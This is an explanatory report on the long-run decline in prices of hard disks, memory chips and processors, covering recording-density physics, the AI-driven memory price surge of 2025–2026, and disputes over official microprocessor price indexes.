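The 1990 price is the least certain of those used to calculate the growth rates. *Historical Notes* gives $9 per megabyte for September 1990, while the lecturer gives $5. At the higher price, storage per dollar would have grown 30% a year to 1990 and 117% a year in the 1990s, a larger contrast between the two periods. Prices before 1980 are also hard to compare with later ones, because the IBM 350 was a mainframe drive and the Morrow was a small unit for personal computers. Large mainframe disks in 1980 probably cost less per megabyte than the Morrow. If so, prices fell somewhat faster before 1980, and more slowly in the 1980s, than these figures suggest.

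The price of hard disk storage fell fastest at the end of the 1990s. In *Historical Notes*, the lowest cost per megabyte fell by 61% between September 1998 and September 1999, but by only about 30% a year between August 2002 and April 2004. The first slowdown therefore came several years before 2010.

A single average over the whole history hides these changes, and some published averages are wrong or cover something other than hard disks. AI Impacts found that storage prices fell tenfold every 4.6 years, both from 1985 to 2015 and over the sixty years from 1955. The sixty-year figure comes from a chart of several storage formats, on which prices drop by thirteen orders of magnitude. Disk prices alone, from the IBM 350 to McCallum's figure for 2015, fell by about 8.5 orders of magnitude without adjusting for inflation, or tenfold every 6.8 years. AI Impacts also reported in 2015 that prices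 had not dropped substantially since 2011.

Computerworld reported that the average cost of a drive's storage had dropped by 41% a year since 1956. Sixty years at that rate would have cut the price by almost fourteen orders of magnitude, far more than it fell. The figure makes sense as annual growth in bytes per dollar, which corresponds to a price fall of 29% a year. Gardner calculates that bytes per dollar grew by 45.4% a year in constant dollars between 1957 and 2014, equivalent to a price fall of 31% a year.

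### Density and the recording head

The price per terabyte is a drive's price divided by its capacity, and capacity is recording density (bits per square inch) times the recorded area. Almost all the progress came from density. The IBM 350 used both sides of fifty 24-inch disks at about 2,000 bits per square inch. (Gardner prints two million, but the ratio he gives between the old and new densities implies 2,000.) A 2.5-inch Seagate drive of 2015 recorded 1.3 trillion bits per square inch, 650 million times as many. It held 5 terabytes, 1.3 million times the capacity of the IBM 350, on roughly one five-hundredth of the area.

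The smaller drive was also much cheaper to build. Gardner estimates that IBM spent about $14,000 to build each IBM 350, assuming a gross margin of 60%, while Western Digital reported an average manufacturing cost of $43 per drive in 2014.

Higher density requires a head that can detect smaller bits. In early drives, the same coil of wire wrote and read data. A magnetised spot passing under the coil induced a voltage, which became weaker as the spots shrank and as smaller platters moved more slowly past the head. In the early 1990s IBM introduced the magnetoresistive head, which kept a coil for writing but read with a thin strip of metal whose electrical resistance changes in a magnetic field. The strip gave a stronger signal than a coil, and engineers could design the reading and writing parts separately. Annual growth in density rose from perhaps 30% to about 60%.

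In 1997 IBM followed with giant magnetoresistive heads. These contain two magnetic layers, each a few nanometres thick, with a non-magnetic metal between them. Current flows more easily when the layers are magnetised in the same direction, and a weak field from the disk is enough to turn the magnetisation of one layer. For several years density roughly doubled annually, and prices fell at a similar pace.

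Kryder's law, the claim that disk density grows exponentially and faster than the number of transistors on a chip, dates from these years. *Scientific American* coined the name in 2005 after Mark Kryder, then chief technology officer of the drive maker Seagate. Network Computing's *Storage Density & Kryder's Law* gives the rate as a thousandfold increase every 10.5 years, or a doubling about every 13 months. That rate fits the late 1990s well but is too fast for the longer history. The Register (2014), citing the *Scientific American* article, reported a 50-million-fold increase over 41 years and called it fantastically faster than Moore's law, which it took to be a doubling every 18 months. That increase is actually slightly slower, at one doubling every 19 months.

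### Why density became harder to raise

The obstacle is heat. The magnetic film on a platter consists of tiny grains, and a bit is a patch of grains magnetised in the same direction. If a bit covers too few grains, its edges become ragged and the signal noisy, so smaller bits require smaller grains. But a grain has to hold its direction against the random energy of its own warmth. The average time before it flips by itself is

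*τ* = *τ*₀ × *e*^(*KV*/*kT*)

where *τ*₀ is about a billionth of a second, *V* is the grain's volume, *K* is the energy per unit of volume that resists reversal, *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. If *KV*/*kT* is 60, the average wait is more than three billion years. Halving the grain's volume reduces the ratio to 30, and the wait to about three hours.

Engineers can compensate with a material that has a higher *K*, but it is also harder to magnetise when writing data, and the strongest alloys available for the tip of a write head limit the field it can produce. Better signal, stable data and easy writing therefore conflict, and each further increase in density required a new way around this conflict.

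Perpendicular recording, which reached the market in 2005, magnetises the film at right angles to its surface instead of along it. A soft magnetic layer under the film strengthens the writing field, so the film can use a material with a higher *K*. The gain ran out within about a decade. Makers also introduced shingled recording, in which each track partly overlaps the one before it. This fits in more tracks, but changing old data means rewriting the neighbouring tracks too. Backblaze does not buy shingled drives because it considers the saving too small to justify the lost speed.

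Another proposal, patterned media, would put each bit on its own pre-formed magnetic island, so that one large, stable grain could replace many small ones. Manufacturers would have to print trillions of islands on every platter, which Grochowski and Fontana (2011) warned would take substantial "invention" in lithography, the process that prints the features of chips. No manufacturer has brought such a drive to market.

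Density kept growing in the 2010s, but much more slowly. *Future Storage Landscape* (Fontana, 2012) describes a 3-terabyte drive that recorded 730 billion bits per square inch. Compared with the Seagate drive of 2015, that implies growth of about 20% a year, the same rate that Fontana, an IBM engineer, used in his planning scenario. He expected makers to reach higher capacities by adding platters. In his example, a drive with three 1-terabyte platters would be followed a year later by a 5-terabyte drive with four platters and 20% higher density.

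Adding platters reduces the price of storage less than increasing density does. Fontana put the cost of one more platter at $9, with $3 for the disk and $6 for two heads. If a platter holds one terabyte, a terabyte can never cost less than $9 to make, however many platters share the motor and case. Doubling the density would halve that minimum. Decad (2013), also of IBM, wrote that makers could no longer rely on density to supply the growing volume of storage customers wanted, and that producing more disk surface required expensive new factories.

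### The Thai floods and Backblaze's purchases

As growth in density slowed, floods in October 2011 shut down factories in Thailand, where the industry had concentrated much of its production. Backblaze's *Farming Hard Drives* describes the effect on the company, which had been paying less each year for storage, from $0.11 per gigabyte in 2009 to a little over $0.04 just before the floods. Prices then jumped, and Backblaze resorted to buying drives from ordinary shops and asking members of the public to buy them on its behalf. The market did not return to normal until 2013.

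Backblaze's records are a useful check on McCallum's because they show what one company paid for 265,332 drives, while McCallum's show the lowest advertised prices. Gardner considers such purchases a better measure of progress than retail prices, which depend on shops' stock and how badly they need cash. Backblaze buys thousands of drives at a time on contracts that guarantee delivery, and says this may cost a dollar or two more per drive than the best retail offer. Even so, the prices in the two sources are close. Backblaze was paying $0.0375 per gigabyte at the end of 2014, and McCallum found a drive at $0.0317 per gigabyte the following May.

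The company's average price per gigabyte fell by 87.4%, from $0.114 in 2009 to $0.0144 in November 2022. The company divides that total by the number of months and gives the rate as 0.52% a month, but the compound rate is about 1.2% a month, or 14% a year. The rate differed across three periods. Without adjusting for inflation, bytes per dollar grew by more than 40% a year up to October 2011, by only about 4% a year from then until the end of 2017, and by about 18% a year over the next five years.

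The floods explain the jump in prices in 2011 and some of the weak growth in storage per dollar up to 2017, because that growth is measured from the low price just before the floods. They can't explain why storage per dollar never returned to its earlier trend. Factories were running normally by 2013, yet growth averaged only 10% a year over the eleven years to 2022. Slower progress in density better explains the lasting change. Mergers may also have contributed. In 2011 and 2012, Seagate took over Samsung's disk business and Western Digital bought Hitachi's, which left three manufacturers. Backblaze says that nobody can tell what drives would have cost otherwise.

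### Kryder and Kim's forecast for 2020

In 2009 Kryder, by then at Carnegie Mellon University, and his student Chang Soo Kim asked whether any other kind of memory could replace the hard disk by 2020. Their paper, *After Hard Drives*, compared 13 technologies, assuming each would solve its remaining problems. They also assumed that disk density would keep growing at about 40% a year.

Reports of their prediction differ. According to *What Comes After Hard Drives?* (2009), a news article that quotes Kryder, a 2.5-inch drive with two platters would hold more than 14 terabytes in 2020 and cost about $40. The Register gives the capacity as more than 40 terabytes. At the assumed growth rate of 40% a year, density would increase 40-fold in eleven years, which would turn a 500-gigabyte drive of 2009 into one of about 20 terabytes. The 14-terabyte figure is closer to that result and would also be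 easier to reach.

Drive makers fell far short of the forecast. In 2020 a 2.5-inch drive with two platters held 2 terabytes, a seventh of the lower forecast. Capacity had grown 13% a year from 500 gigabytes. The forecast price was equivalent to $2.86 per terabyte. In November 2022 Backblaze was still paying five times as much, even though it was buying 3.5-inch drives, which cost less per byte than 2.5-inch ones. At one terabyte a platter, the disk and heads alone would have cost $9 per terabyte by Fontana's figure, about three times the forecast price.

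The forecast was already failing by 2014. The Register found that year that the best 2.5-inch platters held 500 to 667 gigabytes, so density would have had to grow by more than 80% a year to fit 40 terabytes on two of them by 2020. Kryder and Kim had extended a growth rate from a period when perpendicular recording was new, and had assumed that a successor technology would arrive in time to sustain it.

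Kryder and Kim correctly predicted that disks would remain considerably cheaper per terabyte than any competitor in 2020, although the numbers behind that conclusion were less accurate. Flash memory cost nearly ten times as much per gigabyte as disk in 2009 and still cost several times as much in 2020. The prediction held because it depended only on the relative cost of the technologies, and disk's competitors also fell short of the projections.

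### Heat-assisted recording

The industry had counted on heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR) as the successor. A laser in the head heats a spot on the platter to several hundred degrees for about a nanosecond. While hot, the material loses most of its resistance to reversal, so the head can write with an ordinary field. The spot then cools and holds the bit firmly. Makers can therefore use materials with a very high *K*, which allow much smaller grains, but the laser and the parts that focus its light have to survive years of repeated heating a few nanometres above a spinning disk.

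In 2009 a Seagate roadmap showed HAMR drives arriving the next year. A decade later the company still expected volume production to be a year away. In January 2024 Seagate announced 30-terabyte HAMR drives with ten platters of 3 terabytes each. They held ten times as much as the 3-terabyte drive Fontana described in 2012, but capacity per platter had only tripled, growing about 10% a year. The rest of the increase came from using ten platters instead of three. Makers fit in the extra platters partly by filling the case with helium, whose low drag allows thinner disks to spin closer together.

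HAMR had not restored the old rate of price decline by 2025. In 2022 Backblaze predicted a stable street price of $0.01 per gigabyte by mid-2025, with drives of 22 or 24 terabytes. The October 2025 comment in *Disk Prices* put the best value at $480 for 28 terabytes, or $0.017 per gigabyte. The commenter considered only drives suitable for a home server, so cheaper drives may have come closer to the target. Backblaze had made the opposite mistake in 2017. It suggested that prices could not fall much further, but its own costs fell 56% over the next five years.

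## Memory chips: the long price decline and the reversal of 2025 and 2026

Computers use two main kinds of memory chip. DRAM holds the data a processor is working on and loses it when the power goes off. NAND flash, which phones and solid-state drives (SSDs) use for storage, keeps data without power. Prices of both fell at compound rates for decades, though the decline slowed after about 2010, as it did for hard disks. In 2025 prices began rising sharply, and by the autumn of 2026 a gigabit of DRAM cost about eight times as much as before the shortage.

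### Prices before the shortage

John McCallum, who kept the list of disk prices, also recorded memory prices from 1957 onward. The first DRAM chips came out around 1970, so his earliest entries are for older types such as magnetic-core memory. AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte* converts his prices to 2020 dollars and compares them with averages from a graph by Objective Analysis, a market-research firm.

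| Data | Period | Fall in price per year | Time to a factor of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCallum | 1957–2018 | 36% | 5.1 years |
| McCallum | 2010–2018 | 15% | 14 years |
| Objective Analysis | 1991–2019 | 33% | 5.8 years |
| Objective Analysis | 2010–2019 | 12% | 18.5 years |

The two datasets agree closely, although AI Impacts could not tell whether Objective Analysis had collected its own prices or used McCallum's. If prices fall 15% a year for eight years, a dollar buys less than four times as much memory as it did at the start, compared with 35 times as much if they fall 36% a year.

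The trend line probably exaggerates the slowdown because it ends in 2018, when DRAM prices peaked during an earlier shortage. But progress also slowed for a physical reason. DRAM stores each bit as electric charge in a capacitor, and a smaller capacitor holds less charge, which makes the bit harder to read. Designers therefore cannot shrink memory cells as freely as the transistors in a processor.

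No price series for flash is as long as McCallum's. Stanford's begins in 2010 and relies on four approximate points until 2016, when it switches to the cheapest consumer SSD on Amazon each month. In 2009 flash cost about a dollar a gigabyte, nearly ten times what Backblaze was paying for disks. Late in 2025 a 2-terabyte Samsung SSD sold for about $170, or 8.5 cents a gigabyte. These two prices imply a fall of roughly 14% a year before adjusting for inflation. Flash prices had already started to rise by late 2025, so the earlier decline was probably faster. Manufacturers lowered prices by storing more bits in each cell (up to four in the densest chips) and stacking more layers of cells on each chip.

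### Gluts and shortages

A memory factory costs billions of dollars and takes years to build, and most of its costs are the same whether it runs at full or half speed. When prices are high, all the makers order new capacity, and much of it opens at about the same time. Prices then collapse, but the makers keep their factories running as long as the price covers materials and power. They don't invest again until demand catches up, which is too late to prevent the next shortage.

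Few companies still make memory chips. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron took 87% of DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to figures from the market-research firm TrendForce in UDN's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%*. Flash memory has six major suppliers.

The most recent glut came in 2023. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider®* puts memory inventories at 31 weeks of supply early that year. Micron cut investment and production, and its average DRAM price fell by almost half in the 2023 financial year. According to Libnanews' *AMR Price* (2026), based on Micron's annual reports, the price then rose by just over 10% in 2024, just over 40% in 2025 and about 180% in the year to September 2026.

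Multiplying these changes together puts Micron's average price about a sixth below its 2022 level in 2025 and at roughly 2.3 times that level in 2026. Much of the eightfold rise was therefore a recovery from unusually low prices. Micron's average also reflects a shift towards more expensive data-centre products, so it isn't a price index for any one chip.

Our World in Data's *Historical price of memory* (2024), a widely used chart based on McCallum's list, ends in 2023, during the glut. A projection from its last point would start from a price that left memory makers little or no profit.

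### The rise in DRAM prices

DRAM inventories fell from 9.5 weeks of supply in July 2025 to three weeks in early December, according to Contrary Research's *Is the memory shortage intentional*. As inventories fell, contract prices, which makers negotiate with large customers, rose. In Evertiq's *DRAMpocalypse*, TrendForce estimates that contract prices for conventional DRAM rose by 45–50% in the last quarter of 2025 and forecasts a further rise of 90–95% in the first quarter of 2026. The two increases together would nearly triple the price in six months.

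TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year* cites Counterpoint Research, another market-research firm, which wrote in October 2026 that DRAM had once cost 20 to 30 cents a gigabit and now cost about $2. The contract price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip, the current standard for computers, rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. The October 2025 price works out at 54 cents a gigabit, already above that earlier range, so this 5.5-fold rise leaves out the start of the shortage.

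Third-quarter DRAM revenue was just under $200 billion, 369% more than a year earlier, while the number of bits shipped grew by about 4%. If both are year-on-year figures, the average price rose about 4.5-fold. However, Counterpoint's analyst described the 4% as growth "in the quarter", which may mean growth since the second quarter. In that case, shipments could have risen more over the full year, though higher prices would still explain most of the extra revenue.

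By November the rise had slowed. HeadTopics' *AI 수요에도 D램 상승세 둔화, 낸드 23개월 만에 하락 전환* gives an average contract price of $28.00 for an 8-gigabit chip of DDR4, the previous memory standard, up 1.8% from October. The price had risen by between 4% and 25% in each of the previous seven months. Edaily's *D램값 10개월 연속 사상 최고…中업체들 "너무 비싸" 구매 보류* (2026) reported on 2 December that some Chinese buyers had started to postpone purchases because of the price.

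Memory prices depend heavily on the chip and the market. Spot prices, which traders charge for small lots, change daily. In late November, they were well above contract prices (Kwon, 2026, *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족*).

| DRAM price in 2026 | Date | Per gigabit | Per gigabyte | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all DRAM sold | third quarter | $1.90 | $15 | TechRadar |
| DDR5, contract | September | $3.00 | $24 | TechRadar |
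| DDR4, contract | November | $3.50 | $28 | HeadTopics |
| DDR5, spot | 27 November | $3.77 | $30 | Kwon |
| DDR4, spot | 27 November | $5.34 | $43 | Kwon |

The average is lower than the other prices partly because long-term agreements cap the price of nearly half of purchases, by TrendForce's estimate. DDR4 costs more than the newer DDR5 because the three large makers have moved production to newer chips, and smaller companies cannot replace the lost output.

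### Flash, solid-state drives and hard disks

Flash has become more expensive too, though its most quoted price overstates the rise. That price, the contract price of a 128-gigabit chip for memory cards and USB sticks, rose 14-fold from $2.20 in January 2025 to $30.60 in September 2026. It fell 8% in November to $28.20, its first drop in 23 months, as customers switched to other kinds of flash. The chip stores only two bits per cell, and its November price works out to $1.76 a gigabyte. A mainstream 512-gigabit chip cost $13.79 on the spot market late that month, or 22 cents a gigabyte.

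Revenue gives a better idea of what buyers paid on average. Counterpoint's figures in UA.News' *Global NAND revenue rose 23% in the third quarter of 2026* show that flash revenue was about five times its level a year earlier. Unless shipments shrank, the average price per bit rose no more than fivefold. Knight's *NAND contract prices surge over 600% since September 2025, DRAM up ~400%* cites a sevenfold rise in contract prices by May 2026, so many customers must have bought products, or held contracts, whose prices rose less.

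Shop prices jumped at the start of 2026. Kundu, in *The memory shortage is driving up prices for SSDs, GPUs*, found that the Samsung SSD priced at $170 was selling for $440 a month later. Hard disk prices rose too. A 6-terabyte Western Digital drive doubled from $80 to $160, while a 12-terabyte Seagate drive went from $240 to $270 and a 16-terabyte one from $240 to $260. The smallest drive rose most in these examples, although Kundu describes high-capacity drives as the worst affected.

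These prices widened the gap between flash and disk. A terabyte on the Samsung SSD cost under six times as much as one on the 16-terabyte disk before the jump, and more than 13 times as much afterwards.

Some manufacturers responded by putting less memory in their products. Motorola's newest Edge phone has 128 gigabytes of storage, half as much as the previous model, and costs $50 more, according to Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips*. A list of phone prices would show only the extra $50, but a hedonic index would also count the lost storage as a price increase.

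### Why AI takes so much of the supply

AI accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of DRAM chips placed beside the processor so data can travel over thousands of short connections at once. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Why DRAM prices keep rising in the age of AI* describes a server with eight accelerators that contains 1.6 terabytes of HBM and about 3 terabytes of ordinary DDR5. A typical server built in 2025 for non-AI work has less than one terabyte of DRAM.

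The difference in factory capacity is even larger. HBM needs three to four times as many silicon wafers per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM, according to a TrendForce researcher cited in TechRadar's *NAND prices could finally be set to fall*. The AI server's HBM therefore takes as much capacity as 5 to 6 terabytes of DDR5. Counting its ordinary memory too, the AI server uses at least eight times as much capacity as the typical server.

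UDN's *KB證券：記憶體供過於求疑慮遭過度放大 投資人更應重視實際採購動向* reports that the Korean brokerage KB Securities expects HBM's share of the three large makers' DRAM wafers to rise from 22% in 2026 to 32% in 2027. With the same number of wafers and the same technology, that shift would cut conventional DRAM output by 13%. Total output in bits would fall by about 9%, assuming HBM needs 3.5 times as many wafers per bit. New factories and denser chips have to make up this loss before supply can grow.

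HBM is only part of the explanation, because sales of conventional DRAM have recently grown faster. HBM's revenue nearly doubled in the third quarter of 2026, yet its share of DRAM revenue fell. Counterpoint attributes this to agentic AI, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, which also need ordinary servers with ordinary memory. AI companies therefore compete with phone and laptop makers for the same chips. An analyst at the research firm Yole Group says in *被問明年記憶體還漲？* (Sui) that conventional DRAM now earns better margins than HBM, so memory makers may keep some capacity for it.

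Flash became scarce partly because some makers moved flash capacity to DRAM, which was more profitable, in early 2026, when orders for flash already exceeded what they could produce.

Small shortages of memory cause large price increases because buyers have no substitute. A phone maker can slightly reduce the memory in each phone, but it can't ship a phone without any. Demand fell only after the higher costs reached consumers. Phone and PC shipments were each down about 20% in the third quarter of 2026 from a year earlier.

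### Memory in the cost of an accelerator

An accelerator with 200 gigabytes of HBM contains 1,600 gigabits, so each $1 increase in the price per gigabit adds $1,600 to its production cost. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives a price of $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027 for HBM4, the latest generation. At those prices, the accelerator's memory would cost between $4,800 and $8,800.

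The server's ordinary memory adds about as much. Its three terabytes, shared among eight accelerators, come to 3,000 gigabits each. At 25 cents a gigabit, this memory cost $750 per accelerator before the shortage. At the September 2026 contract price for DDR5, it would cost $9,000. Price series that count only the accelerator card omit this increase.

The effect of higher memory prices on the price of AI computing depends on memory's share of the total and on which price the series uses. Stanford charts Epoch AI's quarterly estimates of how production cost divides among HBM, the processor chip, packaging and other parts. If HBM made up half the production cost and doubled in price, the production cost would rise by 50%, which would cancel a year's progress at Epoch AI's growth rate of 49% a year.

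Nvidia's customers would see a smaller percentage increase, because the price they pay also includes Nvidia's profit. If memory rose by $2 a gigabit and Nvidia passed on exactly that cost, a $30,000 accelerator with 200 gigabytes would cost $3,200 more. This 11% increase would offset about three months of progress at the same rate.

### How much of the decline the rise undid

A byte is eight bits, so $1.90 a gigabit is $15.20 a gigabyte. In McCallum's list, the cheapest memory last cost about that much in late 2010. After general inflation, $15.20 in 2026 is worth roughly $10 in 2010 money. The cheapest memory in the list fell to that price in 2011, so adjusting for inflation moves the date by only about a year.

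At AI Impacts' long-run rate of a factor of ten every 5.1 years, an eightfold price rise undoes 4.6 years of decline. At McCallum's rate since 2010, a factor of ten every 14 years, it undoes almost 13 years, and at Objective Analysis's slower rate it undoes nearly 17. The 13-year estimate is close to the time between the two dates when the price was at this level, which suggests that the slow decline continued after AI Impacts' data end.

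The comparison is approximate because McCallum recorded the lowest retail prices, while Counterpoint's $1.90 is the average price makers charge, mostly under contract, for all DRAM, including HBM. Retail buyers also pay for the finished module and the shop's margin, and shops may still be selling stock they bought earlier at a different price. In August 2026 TechSpot reported a comparison by the computer scientist Daniel Lemire that put memory prices back at their 2007 level, three years earlier than the date calculated here. A higher current price gives an earlier date, and DDR5 chips cost $24 a gigabyte under contract by September.

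### When prices might fall

Some analysts expect the shortage to end as earlier ones did. Willy Shih of Harvard Business School points out that memory booms have always ended once new factories opened, and he expects this to happen again in late 2027 or 2028. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix bet on long-term contracts* reports that BNP Paribas has brought its forecast forward by a year. Memory makers either predict a later end or give no date.

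| Forecaster | Forecast in late 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| BNP Paribas | supply and demand close to balance by mid-2027 | Korea JoongAng Daily |
| TrendForce | conventional DRAM prices flat in late 2027, falling in 2028 | Sui |
| Willy Shih | new supply in late 2027 or 2028 | TechRadar |
| Samsung | shortage through 2028 | Kwon |
| Micron | tighter supply in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026 | TechRadar |
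| Yole Group analyst | no reversal even in 2028 or 2029 | Sui |
| SK hynix | shortage through 2030 | Hindustan Times |

Flash spot prices have already fallen about 20% in the weeks after mid-October. TrendForce expects flash contract prices to slip by up to 5% in the first quarter of 2027 and to fall for every type of flash from the second quarter. Chinese cloud companies have cut their SSD orders for 2027 because they have large inventories and cannot get enough GPUs, while flash supply should grow by 25–30%. TrendForce still forecasts that DRAM prices will rise by 5–10% in the first quarter of 2027, with increases narrowing to 0–5% by the third.

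New DRAM factories will take longer. Micron's first new plant in Idaho will not produce wafers until mid-2027, and large Samsung and SK hynix sites will open between 2028 and 2030. Counterpoint expects the industry's DRAM capacity to grow by 50% between 2026 and 2028.

The argument for a lasting change rests on demand and new kinds of contract. TechInsights argues in *Why the AI Memory Shortage Could Keep DRAM and NAND Prices High* that AI has made buyers less sensitive to price. Customers now sign binding agreements of up to five years and pay 25–30% in advance, instead of relying on informal promises. Micron has 26 agreements that oblige customers to pay whether or not they take the chips, and estimates that these will cover more than 35% of its revenue through 2030. SK hynix has committed over half its capacity for 2027 and 2028.

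These agreements might survive a moderate fall in prices. Goldman Sachs calculated that, with 30% paid in advance, Samsung's customers would gain from breaking their contracts only if DRAM prices over the next two years were 32–51% below the bank's forecasts, and SK hynix's customers only if they were 38–54% below. But drops of that size are not unusual. Micron's average price fell by almost half in the 2023 glut. The makers also have an interest in predicting scarcity, because buyers who expect a long shortage are more willing to sign.

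Micron's accounts support the view that the present price is temporary. Its gross margin in the quarter to September 2026 was 86.8%, so production costs were only about 13% of revenue. At Counterpoint's average price of $1.90 a gigabit, production would cost about 25 cents a gigabit, in the middle of the range where DRAM sold before the shortage. This estimate is rough, since Micron also makes flash and its prices may differ from the industry average, but it suggests that scarcity caused most of the price rise and that the cost of making memory changed little.

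A price of 25 cents would leave Micron almost no profit at that cost, so DRAM prices will probably settle somewhat higher unless another glut follows or production becomes cheaper. If the price did return to its 2025 low in 2029, memory per dollar would be no higher than it was four years earlier. If prices had instead kept falling by 15% a year, memory per dollar would have nearly doubled over that period, and at the long-run rate of decline it would have grown sixfold.

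## Processors since 2000 and the dispute over official price indexes

Nordhaus's series stops in 2006, just after processor clock speeds levelled off. Coyle and Hampton extended it to 2022 for central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips that run most programs. They asked whether slower progress in computing could explain many countries' weak productivity growth since the mid-2000s. The official US price index for microprocessors seemed to support that explanation, since it fell more slowly after 2004 and had almost stopped falling by 2013. Economists disagree about whether the index was accurate.

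### Extending the series to 2022

Coyle and Hampton used SPEC's speed scores (for a single task) and rate scores (for throughput) on both integer work, such as compressing video or planning routes, and floating-point work, such as weather forecasting. They matched the scores to chip prices by processor name and turned each price into an hourly cost using Nordhaus's assumptions about interest, depreciation and hours of use. They then fitted a trend that could change slope in 2005, after the end of Dennard scaling, and again in 2015, a year they chose mainly to space the breaks evenly.

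Their results appear as percentages but are base-10 logarithms multiplied by 100. The average for 2000–2005, for example, is 19.5. Since 10^0.195 is 1.57, a dollar bought 57% more computing each year, and the price of a computation fell by 36% a year. The table converts all their rates this way.

| Growth in computing per dollar per year | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integer, throughput | 80% | 29% | 12% |
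| Floating-point, throughput | 82% | 27% | 10% |
| Integer, single task | 29% | 15% | 6% |
| Floating-point, single task | 43% | 21% | −13% |
| Average of the four | 57% | 23% | 3% |

At the average rate at the start of the century, computing per dollar would grow tenfold in about five years. At the average rate after 2005, the same growth would take eleven years, and at the rate since 2015, about 70 years.

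That last rate depends heavily on single-task floating-point work, whose cost appears to have risen. Coyle and Hampton suggest that AI and scientific computing increased demand for chips that do this work well, and that shortages during the pandemic may have raised the cost further. But in the full set of SPEC results, single-task floating-point speed was still improving by about 14% a year, so its cost could rise this fast only if chip prices rose by about 31% a year. The same calculation for single-task integer work gives a price rise of only 3% a year. Makers generally run both tests on the same processors, so the difference probably comes from the small number of chips with known prices. The floating-point estimate uses 208 priced observations, out of almost 5,000 test results. Without that estimate, average growth since 2015 is 9% a year.

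The choice of break dates matters even more. When Coyle and Hampton moved the breaks to 2006, 2013 and 2017, they found that computing per dollar grew by 41% a year until 2006 and by 33% a year from 2006 to 2013, was roughly flat until 2017, and then grew by 16% a year. The same data therefore fit either a lasting slowdown from 2015 or a pause of about four years followed by a partial recovery.

Coyle and Hampton argue that computing can't explain a productivity slowdown that began in the mid-2000s, because the fall in its price did not slow until the mid-2010s. Their main estimates contradict that claim about price, since growth in computing per dollar dropped by more than half in 2005, and the change is statistically significant on three of the four tests. Their claim holds up better with the alternative dates, because the slowdown in 2006 is small and could be due to chance on most of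 the tests.

### Why throughput gained more than single tasks

Single-task speed kept improving after clock speeds stopped rising, but more slowly. In Coyle and Hampton's data, it grew 33% a year on integer work before 2005, 17% a year over the next decade and 9% a year after 2015. Designers found ways to complete more instructions per clock cycle, and later let chips exceed their normal clock speed for short periods.

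The additional cores in newer chips speed up a single program only if its work can be divided. Suppose 90% of the work can be spread over any number of cores and the other 10% has to run on one. With four cores, the program takes 10% + 90%/4, or 32.5%, of its original time, so it runs about three times as fast. With 16 cores it runs 6.4 times as fast, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast. This limit is known as Amdahl's law. The law does not apply to the throughput tests, which run separate copies of a program, although the copies compete for memory. Integer throughput accordingly grew by 42% a year between 2005 and 2015, faster than before.

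Buyers of desktop computers did not benefit fully from this. In *Measuring Moore's Law*, Flamm (2021) used SPEC results to show that the integer throughput of Intel's desktop processors grew by 47% a year from 2000 to 2004 but by only 25% a year from 2005 to 2012. Most of Coyle and Hampton's scores come from servers, which handle many separate jobs and can use far more cores. Heat eventually limited the gains from adding cores too. Flamm cites a 2013 projection that by 2018 up to half of a chip's cores might have to stay off at any time to prevent overheating.

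### Adding graphics processors and cloud rentals

A CPU index leaves out work that has moved to other chips. Coyle and Hampton therefore combined theirs with data on 470 GPUs, whose computing per dollar grew by 39% a year before 2015 and 21% a year afterwards. They did not know how much of the world's computing GPUs do, so they tried three sets of weights. In two, the GPU share starts at 1% in 2006 and grows by 10% or 30% a year, reaching about 5% or 50% at the end. The third follows the share of GPUs in the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, and ends at 45%.

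For 2015–2022, the combined index grows by 4% a year with the smallest share, 15% with the Top500 share and 21% with the largest, compared with 3% for CPUs alone. The assumed weights thus account for nearly all of the difference. With the largest share, the combined index grows slightly faster than the GPU index, although half or more of its weight is on CPUs. This happens because GPUs had already become cheaper relative to their 2006 level, so each shift of weight towards them lowers the average cost further. The saving is real for users who move suitable work to GPUs, but means little to those whose programs can't run efficiently on them.

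Coyle and Hampton built a separate index for cloud computing from the hourly prices of two popular classes of Amazon server in the UK, adjusted for hardware improvements that Amazon announced. Prices fell fastest around late 2013, as Microsoft entered the market, and more slowly after that. The adjusted and unadjusted prices also diverged around that time, so better hardware and competition probably both made cloud computing cheaper.

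### How official indexes treat a new chip

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses its Producer Price Index to measure the prices that manufacturers receive. For microprocessors it apparently used the matched-model method, which compares each product's price with its price in the previous period. This avoids having to judge quality, because the product does not change.

A matched-model index works if makers reprice old chips when better ones arrive. Suppose a maker sells a processor for $300, then launches one that is 50% faster at the same price. If it cuts the old chip to $200, the index falls by a third, as does the price per unit of performance. If it leaves the old chip at $300, the index doesn't move. The new chip has no earlier price for comparison, so it enters the index only in the next period, and the index never counts the performance gain. A hedonic index can count that gain because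 it compares new chips with old ones.

Coyle and Hampton found that official chip prices fell much more slowly than their own measure up to 2015, as Nordhaus had found for computers. But the official index they use covers "other semiconductor devices", a category that includes parts such as wafers and heat sinks. The official microprocessor index fell by 48% a year between 2000 and 2004, faster than their own measure for 2000–2005. From 2004 to 2013 it fell by an average of 18% a year, almost the same as the 19% they found for 2005–2015. Their data therefore do not show that the official microprocessor index understated the decline.

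### Intel's list prices and the case against the official index

The strongest criticism of the index comes from Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*. They studied the list prices of Intel, the dominant producer, which are wholesale prices for trays of 1,000 chips. Intel cut the list price of every desktop processor introduced in 2000 or 2001 within a year of launch. It did so for about 60% of the chips introduced between 2004 and 2009, and only about 20% of those introduced from 2010 to 2012.

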